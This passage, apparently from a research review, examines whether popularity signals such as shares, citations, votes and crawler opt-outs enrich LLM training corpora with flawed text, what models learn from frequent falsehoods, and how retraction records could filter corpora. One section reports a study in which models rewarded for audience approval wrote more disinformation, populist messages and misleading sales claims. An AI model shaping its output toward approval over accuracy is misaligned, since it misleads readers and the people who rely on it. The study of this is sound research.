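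The effect on sharing seems to be larger. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, studied 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, *The Guardian*, the *New York Post* and *The New York Times*. After adjusting for other article characteristics, they found that negative articles received 91% more shares than the rest (98% more on Facebook and 34% more on Twitter). Unlike the Upworthy trials, this study compares different stories, so negative articles may have been shared more because they reported more important events. Watson and colleagues also review earlier studies with the opposite result, including one in which positive articles were more likely to make the *New York Times* list of most-emailed stories.

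Neither study of negativity measured accuracy, and a negative article, such as one about a famine, may be entirely correct. The results are good evidence that alarming material gets disproportionate attention, but they don't show that inaccurate material does.

### Citations and failed replications

Scientific papers allow a different test because other researchers sometimes repeat the experiments. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) analysed 80 papers from three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*. These were papers for which experts had also bet on whether the result would hold up. A paper counted as replicated if the new study found an effect in the same direction with a p-value of 0.05 or lower.

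Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than papers that replicated. The gap in yearly citations was almost 16. For comparison, recent papers in *Nature* and *Science* received about 40 citations a year, and those in the top psychology journals received between 3 and 6.

News coverage badly distorted the total by presenting a difference in citations as a ratio. The paper reports a difference of 153 citations between papers that failed to replicate and those that succeeded, but UC San Diego's press release, *A New Replication Crisis*, said that papers that fail to replicate "are cited 153 times more". The release also gave a figure of 300 times for *Nature* and *Science*, which the research magazine Horizons repeated in *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations*.

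The actual ratio is probably a little under 2. The data contain 20,252 citing papers, or about 253 for each of the 80 originals, half of which failed to replicate. A gap of 153 citations between the two groups puts their averages at roughly 330 and 177, a ratio of 1.9. This is a rough estimate because the 153 comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the three projects.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy then read a sample of papers that cited the failed studies after the replication results came out. Only 12% acknowledged the failure. The rest often repeated the original finding as if it still stood, and each paper that did so may make the claim more prevalent in a training corpus.

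However, one failed replication does not show that a finding is false. The new study may have been too small or departed from the original method. The replication projects also usually repeated only one of a paper's several experiments, and in economics this was not always the main one. A p-value cutoff of 0.05 treats a replication that narrowly misses it the same as one that fails completely.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy accept that the measure is noisy, but two of their other results don't depend on the cutoff. When they used the size of the replicated effect instead, a paper whose effect held up in full had 85 fewer citations than one whose effect vanished, although this was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Papers that experts had bet against also had more citations (p = 0.007). The effects in the failed replications averaged close to zero, so most were probably not near misses. The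 failed group plausibly contains more false findings, though the label proves little about any single paper.

Replicators could also skew the results by choosing famous papers that look doubtful. These projects mostly avoided this by covering experimental papers published in particular journals during a set period.

The more serious problem is that the result depends on the sample and the analysis. Within the psychology project alone, the citation gap is small and not significant. When earlier researchers pooled all the projects without adjustment, papers with weaker replication results had slightly fewer citations. This may be because psychology papers replicate less often and attract fewer citations than those in *Nature* and *Science*, which would hide a gap within each group. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) also reports that citations do not predict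 whether a finding replicates. A sample of 80 papers from elite journals can't settle this, and SCORE, a larger replication programme, is a better place to look.

Studies also disagree about whether researchers cite a paper less after it fails to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in citations after the replication results appeared. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, examined 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average decline of 14% over 14 years. Their larger sample makes a decline more believable, but a decline of that size still leaves the papers with most of the citations they would otherwise have had.

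### Reputable outlets also get a lot of attention

False stories can get more shares on average than true ones even when most shares go to accurate material. Suppose a site lists 1,000 accurate articles with 100 shares each and 20 false ones with 170 shares each. Each false article has 70% more shares than each accurate one, but the accurate articles together have 97% of all shares.

It is unclear whether the real proportions are that lopsided. McLoughlin and colleagues note that estimates of how common misinformation is vary widely, partly because researchers define it differently. Some rankings suggest that reputable outlets hold a large part of the audience. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that 15 of their 710 misinformation sites were among the 10,000 most visited domains, and that reputable news sites were more common than misinformation sites among the top million. *Network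 Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) lists the 50 news sites that users shared most on Telegram. They include *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and Reuters, but also *The Epoch Times*, which scores below 0.33 for reliability in that study.

Links may favour reputable outlets more strongly, since the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and Wikipedia have all ranked among the most central sites. But the ranking of a few famous sites is little evidence about the millions below them. A proper test would compare the accuracy of heavily linked and rarely linked pages on the same topic.

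### Unreliable sites in training corpora

There appear to be few published counts of how much text in C4, Common Crawl or newer corpora comes from sites with low reliability ratings. Researchers have examined C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, more closely than most corpora. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises audits that found C4 skewed towards Wikipedia, patents and American news such as *The New York Times*. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis that found white supremacist, propaganda and conspiracy content in it. These findings are compatible in a corpus that size, but they don't measure how much of its text is unreliable.

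Such a count would also leave much of the web unrated. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, the most frequent domains in Common Crawl in December 2025 included Blogspot, WordPress, Fandom and eBay. Millions of unrelated people write on these platforms, so a single rating for each domain would mean very little.

The closest large audit measures government control of the media instead. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for pages from state media, which they define broadly enough to include public broadcasters such as the BBC. An outside database classifies each outlet as controlled by the state or editorially independent. Multiplying their percentages gives each group's share of all English pages:

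| English pages in FineWeb | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets, share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The rise from 39% to 93% happened mainly because independent outlets almost vanished from the corpus. Controlled outlets' share of the whole corpus grew only slightly. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the jump since late 2024 to publishers opting out of crawling, which cut the number of pages from independent outlets several-fold and affected controlled outlets far less. An earlier jump, in 2016, came from an increase in content from controlled outlets.

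The state-control label does not measure reliability. It covers Al Jazeera and Voice of America, which the database reclassified in 2025. The audit applies the 2025 labels to every year, but the 2022 labels give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

The proportions are very different in languages with little text online, so a low share of state media in English doesn't imply a low share elsewhere. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus, and more than half of those pages come from controlled outlets. They supply 7.7% of the Norwegian Nynorsk pages, all from independent broadcasters.

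Opt-outs affect other subjects too. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) lists the largest sites that a corpus loses if its builders respect crawling opt-outs. The news sites on the list, including the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, account for about 1 billion tokens. The medical sites, including WebMD, Healthline and the *JAMA* journals, account for about 10 billion. If less careful health sites stay in the corpus, flawed pages become a larger share of the medical text even though nobody selected them for their popularity.

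### How much selection changes the mix

A simple formula shows how much any of this could matter. Let f be the share of pages on a topic that are flawed, and let k be how many times as likely a flawed page is to be selected as a sound one. After selection, the flawed share is

k × f / (k × f + 1 − f)

If 10% of pages are flawed and a flawed page is 1.5 times as likely to be selected as a sound one (k = 1.5), flawed pages make up 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.90), or about 14%, of the selected pages. Two independent selection stages that each favour flawed pages by 1.5 give k = 2.25 and a share of 20%. If only 1% of pages are flawed, a k of 1.5 raises the share to about 1.5%. Selection therefore raises the share of flawed pages most, in percentage points, on topics where they are already common.

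The studies suggest some rough values for k. The last column shows what would happen to a topic with 10% flawed pages if selection followed each pattern exactly.

| Pattern | Rough k | Flawed share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets of checked rumours (Vosoughi and colleagues) | 1.7 | 16% |
| Willingness to share headlines (McLoughlin and colleagues) | 1 | 10% |
| Citations, all three projects (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy) | 1.9 | 17% |
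| Citations, psychology project alone | near 1 | about 10% |
| News sites that allow Common Crawl's crawler (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | 1.7 | 16% |

The last row assumes that 45% of reputable sites and 5% of misinformation sites block the crawler, so k is 0.95/0.55. The estimate counts sites rather than pages and applies only to new crawls. Even so, publishers' decisions to block crawlers could shift the mix about as much as Twitter users' preference for false rumours.

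There is fairly strong evidence that false rumours spread more than true ones on Twitter, and stronger evidence that outrage and negativity attract attention whether or not a story is true. But corpus builders selected pages with Reddit votes, not retweets, and McLoughlin and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to Reddit. For citations, a gap as large as the one in the table is plausible in the most prestigious journals, but there is little reason to assume it for science as a whole. No study here gives a value of k for links, and it could well be below 1. If sound pages were 1.5 times as likely to be selected as flawed ones, choosing well-linked sites would make the corpus more accurate, reducing the flawed share from 10% to about 7%.

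## What models learn from frequent claims and popular posts

Even if popularity raises the share of flawed pages in a corpus, the harm depends on what models learn from them. Models don't simply repeat each claim in proportion to its effective weight, and they sometimes favour true claims. Popular text could also do harm unrelated to any particular claim, for example by making a model reason less carefully.

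### Common misconceptions and rare facts

The best-known test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods is TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022. According to *TriEval* (2026), it has 817 questions designed to make models confidently state something false. *DISCO* (2025) gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. Models often answer Gillette, probably because of advertising slogans in their training data. The right answer is that no razor is objectively the best.

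TruthfulQA is good evidence that models repeat common myths, but weaker evidence that frequency is the cause, because the benchmark doesn't measure how often each myth and its correction occur in a corpus. It also provides little evidence about current models. Scores for the strongest models of 2026 are hard to find, and a high score would be hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been public for years and are probably in many corpora.

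The benchmark's format can also inflate scores. Its creators have since released a version with 791 questions, and they now recommend asking models to choose between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one. But the correct answer to a question about a myth is often a denial, so a model could do well by preferring answers that contain "not". *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove surface cues like this one, partly by writing false answers that contain negations and hedges but still assert the myth. It is therefore unclear how much better models have become at resisting popular myths, as opposed to recognising this benchmark.

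Krestnikov cites *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) as evidence that a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how many documents mention it. A correction that appears on only a few pages may therefore be too rare for the model to learn, as well as being outnumbered by the false version.

### Correct and false answers in equal numbers

Krestnikov tested whether models prefer correct answers for any reason other than frequency. He generated 5,000 mathematical problems and included each one twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so that both kinds were equally frequent. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another all the errors for a given type of problem followed a single false rule.

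He then measured how much of the model's probability went to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every wrong solution the error generator could produce)

A model that copied the corpus's frequencies would score 50%, so a higher score shows a preference for the correct answer. Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which is misleading. If a problem has ten equally common wrong answers, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer then scores higher in every comparison, even though the model has no preference for it beyond its frequency.

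The difference turned out to be large. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution beat a single random error in 87.4% of comparisons, but its share was only 59.0%. Against the consistent false rule, its share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when all the solutions had the same length. In other words, the model had no preference for the truth when the errors were consistent. Larger models, trained on a bigger corpus of the same kind, showed the same pattern:

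| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% |

This matters for popular misconceptions because they are consistent errors. Pages that repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon all make the same mistake, whereas typing errors in a date mostly differ. Suppose 100 pages give the year a bridge opened, and only 40 are right. If the other 60 are spread evenly over ten wrong years, a model that copies frequencies gives the right year a probability of 40% and each wrong year 6%, so the right year is its most likely answer. If all 60 repeat the same wrong year, that year becomes the most likely answer. Most of the protection against scattered errors comes from their being split among many wrong answers, and the extra preference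 that Krestnikov measured adds a little.

His other experiments agree with this finding. When 60% of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When 80% followed it, the model did so in 90% of comparisons. When the errors were random and there were four for every correct solution, the correct solution still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% that copying frequencies would give.

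He also tried the idea on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing France with Japan, Paris with Tokyo and so on throughout half of the text. Models preferred the original paragraph to the altered one in only 46 to 49% of comparisons.

It is still unknown why models prefer correct answers to random errors. The paper's title refers to the idea that a model can store the truth more compactly than unrelated errors. Krestnikov designed two experiments to test this, but neither supported it, and he has withdrawn the claim. As an exception to the main result, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% when a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, so models sometimes prefer the correct solution to a consistent error.

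A bigger limitation is that these models are small and were trained almost entirely on mathematics. A model trained on the whole web also learns related facts, such as how wide the Great Wall is, which might help it reject a myth. True and false pages on the web also differ in style and source. Krestnikov cites earlier work in which models trained on conflicting statements tended to follow the more formal one, and a model may similarly learn which sources are reliable. His experiments deliberately removed such clues. They show that the training objective alone doesn't reliably favour the truth, but they don't measure how much the rest of a large model's training data can make up for this.

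### From false answers to decisions

A model can also learn a frequent falsehood in a shallow way, repeating it when asked directly but not relying on it elsewhere. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They further trained eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained the same models on matching text with the true capitals.

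The researchers first checked directly whether the model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one. They then used the model's answers in a guessing game that never appears in the training text. The board has eight city cards, including the true and false capitals. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits its answers.

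| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False card picked, after true → false training | Game accuracy, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

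Across all eight models, the false capital won 95.8 to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, however, false training raised the rate of picking the false card by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with true training.

Part of this gap comes from the rules of the game. Four of the seven questions separate the true card from the false one, and the false card normally needs at least three of those four answers to win. If each answer favours the false card with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of this is

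4q³(1 − q) + q⁴

On a single question of this kind, the smallest model favoured the false card 42% of the time after false training and about 28% after true training. Applying the formula to these rates gives 21% and 7%, close to the rates in the table. But most of the gap arises before the rule applies, since the same model favoured the false capital every time in the direct test. That test uses simple statements much like those in the training text, so it may mostly measure how well the model has learned a sentence.

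Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points while its false picks rose by only 10.3 points, so it also chose unrelated cities more often. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the mixture can point to a third card. A model could also pass the direct test for a capital and still pick the false one in the game. In a version with 500 false statements per capital, the smallest model still preferred the true capital on the direct test in 15 of 33 cases, yet those cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which false training turned a correct pick into the false one.

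Tian and Rizoiu also studied a real rumour from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on text that included 100 passages based on the posts, less than 2% of the total, and asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of its 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183.

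The test passages paired each number (24 or 183) with each description (charged over deliberately lit fires, or arrested for arson) to separate the effect of the number from that of the wording. The arrest wording led the model to claim arson arrests in 7 of 12 answers with 24 and in 8 of 12 with 183. The accurate wording never did, even with the inflated number. These are small samples from one model, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance. Counting the pages that contain "183" would therefore be a poor measure of how common this rumour is in a corpus, and correcting only the number would leave most of the rumour uncorrected.

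Later training didn't reliably undo the damage. After further training on text without the false statements, the model began its answer with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on true statements fixed the direct answers, but accuracy in the game depended on how the falsehoods had been introduced. When they had replaced the true statements, game accuracy after correction was 10.8%, worse than guessing, while models that had never seen the falsehoods reached 88.4% after the same correction. When the falsehoods had appeared alongside true statements, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. A web corpus is closer to the second case, so the 10.8% result may be weak evidence about ordinary pretraining.

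### Training on popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) test popularity most directly in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They compared models trained further on either tweets that had attracted a lot of attention or tweets that had attracted none. The tweets came from a collection of a million public posts from 2021 to 2023.

The researchers defined junk in two ways, each with its own control group:

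| Definition | Junk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total | Over 100 tokens, with no engagement at all |
| Content | Posts labelled as junk, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and boasts about lifestyle | Posts labelled as high quality, such as accurate, thoughtful or educational ones |

The engagement definition selects posts from the extremes of the collection. Only about 3% of posts had more than 500 interactions, and only about 1% were longer than 100 tokens. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled the posts for the content definition, and its labels matched human judgments 76% of the time. An earlier version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* reports that these labels had almost no correlation with popularity (0.065) and a moderate one with length (0.463), so popular tweets were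 not noticeably worse than others by these labels.

Each group contained 1.22 million tokens, so the amount of text can't explain the results. The researchers used four models that were already pretrained and tuned to follow instructions: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. They trained each model on the tweets for three passes, then repeated the instruction tuning with 5,000 examples so that a model wouldn't fail just because it had stopped following instructions. They also mixed junk and control posts in different proportions to see whether more junk did more harm.

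The scores below are out of 100, for Llama 3 8B with the engagement definition. "No tweets" is the original model after the same instruction tuning.

| Test | No tweets | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
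| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy score (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

A model trained only on short, viral tweets did much worse than one trained only on long, ignored tweets, but a mix with 20% viral tweets did almost no harm compared with one that had none. Training on the ignored tweets also did some damage. It lowered both ability scores by 4 or 5 points and raised the psychopathy score, which comes from a multiple-choice personality test, from 2.2 to 39.7. That test seems to react strongly to any training on tweets, so its results are hard to interpret.

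Junk defined by its content had weaker effects. Training on junk instead of high-quality posts lowered Llama's science score from 76.6 to 67.7 and its long-text score from 93.8 to 86.2. Both losses disappeared once high-quality posts made up 20% of the mixture.

Llama was also unusually sensitive. The next table shows how many points lower each model scored after training on engagement junk than after training on the control tweets:

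| Model | Science questions, with reasoning | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.9 | 0.8 |

The effect goes in the same direction in all four models, which makes a chance result less likely. But the most recent, Qwen3 4B, lost hardly any of its ability to use long texts.

### Popularity, length and attempted repairs

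Short tweets could harm a model simply by getting it used to short text. Xing and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Llama, selecting tweets by length alone and by popularity alone:

| Tweets selected by | Science score, control → junk | Drop on long texts | Rise in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 75.2 → 65.2 | 16.9 | 28.6 |
| Popularity only | 70.7 → 54.1 | 13.7 | 6.4 |
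| Both | 72.1 → 57.2 | 18.7 | 20.8 |

Popularity was a better indicator of the harm than length, as the paper's summary says, but only on the science questions. Length made more difference on the other two tests. Popularity still had a substantial effect on its own, and hidden differences in length probably don't explain that effect, since popularity and length were nearly unrelated in the wider collection.

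The harm seems to come from viral tweets rather than from popularity in general. Ignored tweets were no better for the model than long tweets of any popularity, and gave a slightly lower science score (70.7 against 75.2). The pattern was similar in the earlier version of the paper, where the control group allowed tweets with up to 500 interactions and the control model scored 74.9, compared with 72.1 in the current version. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they give no reason to think that moderately popular tweets are worse than ignored ones.

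The researchers examined the wrong answers and found that in 84% of the failures after junk training, the model answered without any reasoning. This was also the most common failure after control training, but the viral tweets made it much more frequent. Repetition can't explain the increase, because exact duplicates were less common in the junk (5.1%) than in the control data (14.1%). The junk was angrier and more negative, which fits the evidence that such posts attract attention, but the study doesn't establish that tone caused the decline.

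The researchers then tried several repairs on the Llama model trained entirely on engagement junk. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, it reasoned more often but made even more errors. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, partly because the stronger model supplied some of the missing facts and logic. Further instruction tuning with 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, helped only partly, and further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text helped less. The best retraining results were still 17.3 points below the original model's on the science questions and 9 points below on long texts.

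The paper's conclusion that the damage is deeply ingrained is a strong claim given how little repair was tried. The repair used 2.4 million tokens, while the original models learned from trillions. Part of the remaining gap is also unrelated to popularity, since the control tweets had lowered the science score by 5 points. The decline mostly disappeared when the researchers used a learning rate a tenth as large, so that each training step changed the finished model less. The size of the effect therefore depends on the learning rate as well as on what the tweets contain.

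### Whether the tweet results extend to pretraining

Xing and colleagues trained only existing models, with up to 8 billion parameters in their main results, and added popular text in a concentrated batch at the end, whereas pretraining mixes it with trillions of other tokens. They found that 20% junk did little harm, which suggests that a small share of viral tweets would do even less harm in a full corpus, although nobody has tested this directly.

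Short tweets also rarely reach a web corpus as separate documents, because login walls block crawlers and filters remove very short pages. The popular text that does get through is often quite different. For example, the upvoted Reddit answers that helped train the successful DCLM classifier were explanations. A high vote count in a forum for explanations may be a useful signal even if a high retweet count is harmful.

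The experiment doesn't show that popular posts teach models false claims, either. The science questions require facts, but the tweets weren't about those facts, and most failures came from models skipping the reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of misinformation or conspiracy theories, because neither definition of junk sorts posts by topic. A better test would train models on true and false posts that are equally popular, and on popular and ignored posts that are equally accurate, then ask the models about the claims in those posts.

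No independent replication appears to have been published yet. The evidence is good enough to justify caution about ending a model's training with a large number of viral tweets, as a developer might do to keep the model up to date. It is much less informative about selecting web pages by links or votes.

### Training on audience approval

Popularity can also enter training more directly, when developers reward a model for writing what an audience likes. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. For the social media task, each model wrote two posts about the same news article, and 20 simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winning posts. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The study included similar tasks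 with sales pitches and election messages.

This is a small version of choosing training text by votes, with the advantage that both posts cover the same event. The paper's summary highlights a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is correct for Qwen with the second method, where the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. It is also the largest of eight results, because El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar traits instead of short biographies:

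| Model and simulated audience | Change in disinformation, winning posts only | Change, winning posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, readers with biographies | +139% | +189% |
| Llama, readers with biographies | −15% | −29% |
| Qwen, readers with demographic traits | −12% | +77% |
| Llama, readers with demographic traits | −25% | −3% |

Disinformation fell in five of the eight cases, even though the trained models were more popular with their audience in all of them. Populist language in election messages and misleading claims in sales pitches increased in all eight, although some of the increases in misleading claims were small compared with the variation between runs. Approval therefore rewarded a persuasive tone more reliably than it rewarded false news. This fits earlier evidence on outrage and negative headlines.

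The measure of disinformation is also broad. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each post with the article and flagged invented details, so a post that gave 80 deaths when the article said "at least 78" counted as disinformation. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 social media examples. The simulated readers are a larger weakness, since real readers may know enough to reject a false post. El and Zou tested real people's preferences only for sales pitches, where people preferred the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That result doesn't show whether people would notice invented news.

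Evidence from real users is scarcer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used a million conversations with the Meta AI assistant, 10% of which included a "love" reaction from the user. The researchers trained a model to predict which responses would get one. Users sometimes gave the reaction to answers they believed were factually correct, but the model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. It gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages, many of them farewells, and the researchers concluded it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

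## Retraction records

Links and votes are at best indirect evidence of accuracy, so a corpus builder needs more direct evidence to correct the weighting. For scientific papers, the most explicit evidence is a retraction, in which the journal or publisher announces that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The paper usually stays online. As Oppenlaender explains in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), publishers typically add a notice giving the reason, change the title and watermark the PDF.

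The journal's editor or publisher makes the decision. Many follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation for publishers that revised its advice in 2025. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists the criteria for each kind of notice:

| Notice | When editors issue it | Status of the findings |
|---|---|---|
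| Correction | A small error that doesn't affect the conclusions, with no misconduct | They stand |
| Expression of concern | Credible and significant concerns, but inconclusive evidence or an unfinished investigation | Unknown |
| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct, such as fabrication, plagiarism or manipulated peer review | Readers should not rely on them |

Some grounds for retraction don't require a false claim. A plagiarised paper may be entirely correct, and so may one whose authors nobody can verify. Expressions of concern are meant as warnings while an investigation continues, but they can also be permanent, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

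### The Retraction Watch database

Retraction Watch is a news site that has logged retractions since 2010. Crossref, a non-profit that registers DOIs (the permanent identifiers of scholarly papers), bought the site's database in 2023 and made it free to use. At the time, Crossref counted 43,000 retractions in the database and 14,000 that publishers had registered themselves. Without the overlap, the total was about 50,000, so the database lacked roughly 7,000 of the retractions that publishers had registered.

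Retraction Watch says its database had over 68,000 retractions by November 2026. The 8 September version contained 66,764 retractions, 3,713 expressions of concern, 1,509 corrections and 160 reinstatements, according to *Retracted, but still cited* (Thornhill, 2026).

According to Crossref's *Changes to delivery of Retraction Watch metadata*, anyone can download the whole database as a single file, which Crossref updates every working day. A program can also look up a single paper, whose record shows any retraction, its date, and whether the information came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch. Crossref warns that the same retraction may appear more than once, from different sources. Crossref's *Ticket of the month* (2024) adds that publishers have registered some retractions that Retraction Watch lacks, so a careful builder would use both lists. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*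 describes a larger open database with more than 130,000 records, although these include withdrawn work as well as retractions.

### Matching retractions to a corpus

No corpus builder appears to have published an account of removing retracted papers. If the corpus stores a DOI for each paper, a program can compare those DOIs with the ones in the database, but the builder must first discard every database row that isn't a retraction. Thornhill found 2,471 DOIs in the database for papers that no journal had ever retracted. The most cited is a 2020 paper describing a COVID-19 test, which its journal corrected but did not retract. The builder must also handle reinstatements carefully, because a replacement paper can carry the same DOI as the retracted original.

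Many documents in a corpus have no DOI, so the builder has to match them by title. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a public corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The search used title and year, and every paper had a unique title of at least 30 characters. Gracia estimates that about 12,229 of them are in the corpus, roughly a third. In health and biology the share was 48%.

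Gracia's matching rule failed its initial check, in which 25 of 30 matches were correct. He kept the rule, checked 150 new matches, and found that 145 were correct. He then adjusted his estimate for that precision. An AI model did the checking, so the figures depend on its judgment. In 79% of the correct matches, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction, so a model trained on peS2o would be trained on most of these papers as if they were ordinary science.

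Title matching also misses papers. Publishers often put "RETRACTED:" in front of a title, so an exact search fails unless the program removes the word first. A preprint, the version that authors post before a journal accepts the paper, usually has its own DOI and sometimes a different title. The Retraction Watch database covers preprints, according to Typefi's *What is the Retraction Watch database?*, but when a journal retracts the final article, the preprint doesn't automatically get a notice.

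A builder could look for these versions with software that finds duplicate text. But that software rarely catches reworded text, so it would miss most preprints whose authors rewrote them heavily during peer review.

### Which retractions to act on

The next decision is whether to remove every retracted paper or only those with unreliable findings. For the papers that Gracia matched, publishers gave these reasons, sometimes several for the same paper:

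| Reason | Share of matched papers |
|---|---|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

A paper mill sells fabricated manuscripts, so its papers are poor training data whether or not a particular claim is true. By contrast, a paper retracted for duplicate publication repeats work its authors published elsewhere, and the other copy may still be in good standing.

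These categories are less clear-cut than they look. Oppenlaender, who analysed 46,087 retractions from ten publishers, puts plagiarism at 31%, partly because he counts copyright claims and similar codes under the same heading. Publishers often fail to give a usable reason. The database marks 9,526 of the 10,094 retractions by IEEE, a large engineering society, as having notices with little or no information. And when a journal retracts a large batch of papers at once, some may be by authors who had no part in the fraud. COPE now advises editors to offer these authors a fresh review before publishing the notices.

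A dataset builder who can't tell why each paper was retracted could reasonably remove them all. Retracted papers are a tiny part of any large corpus, so losing some accurate ones would do little harm.

### Texts that repeat the finding

Removing the paper leaves every text that repeats its findings. Thornhill counted 979,533 citations to 46,425 retracted papers, or about 21 each. If a quarter of the citing works repeat the finding, removing the retracted paper eliminates one of roughly six documents that make the claim. (The average is pulled up by famous papers, so for a typical retracted paper there would be fewer.)

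Most of these works cannot contain a warning, because about two-thirds of the citations with a usable date came before the retraction. A builder needs the citing papers' reference lists to find them, and corpora often lack these lists. Gracia wanted to trace citations within peS2o, but only 3 of the 3,001 papers he checked had a reference section. An outside citation index would help, but it would not distinguish a review that relies on a retracted trial from one that criticises it.

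The problem extends well beyond ordinary papers. Retraction Watch published *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* and has also covered a system that found scores of retracted papers in Cochrane reviews, which doctors use as summaries of medical evidence. COPE tells editors to retract a review if its conclusions depend on retracted work, but someone has to notice the retracted work first. News stories and social media posts rarely have formal citations, so a builder would have to search for the claim itself. That is much harder than matching a title, and it would also turn up articles explaining that the claim was wrong.

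### Citations after retraction

Authors keep citing retracted papers for years. Thornhill found that 33.4% of the dated citations came after the retraction, with a median gap of 614 days. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared. But the share is still 21.4% when counting only citations made more than a year after the retraction, which is too high for slow publishing alone to explain.

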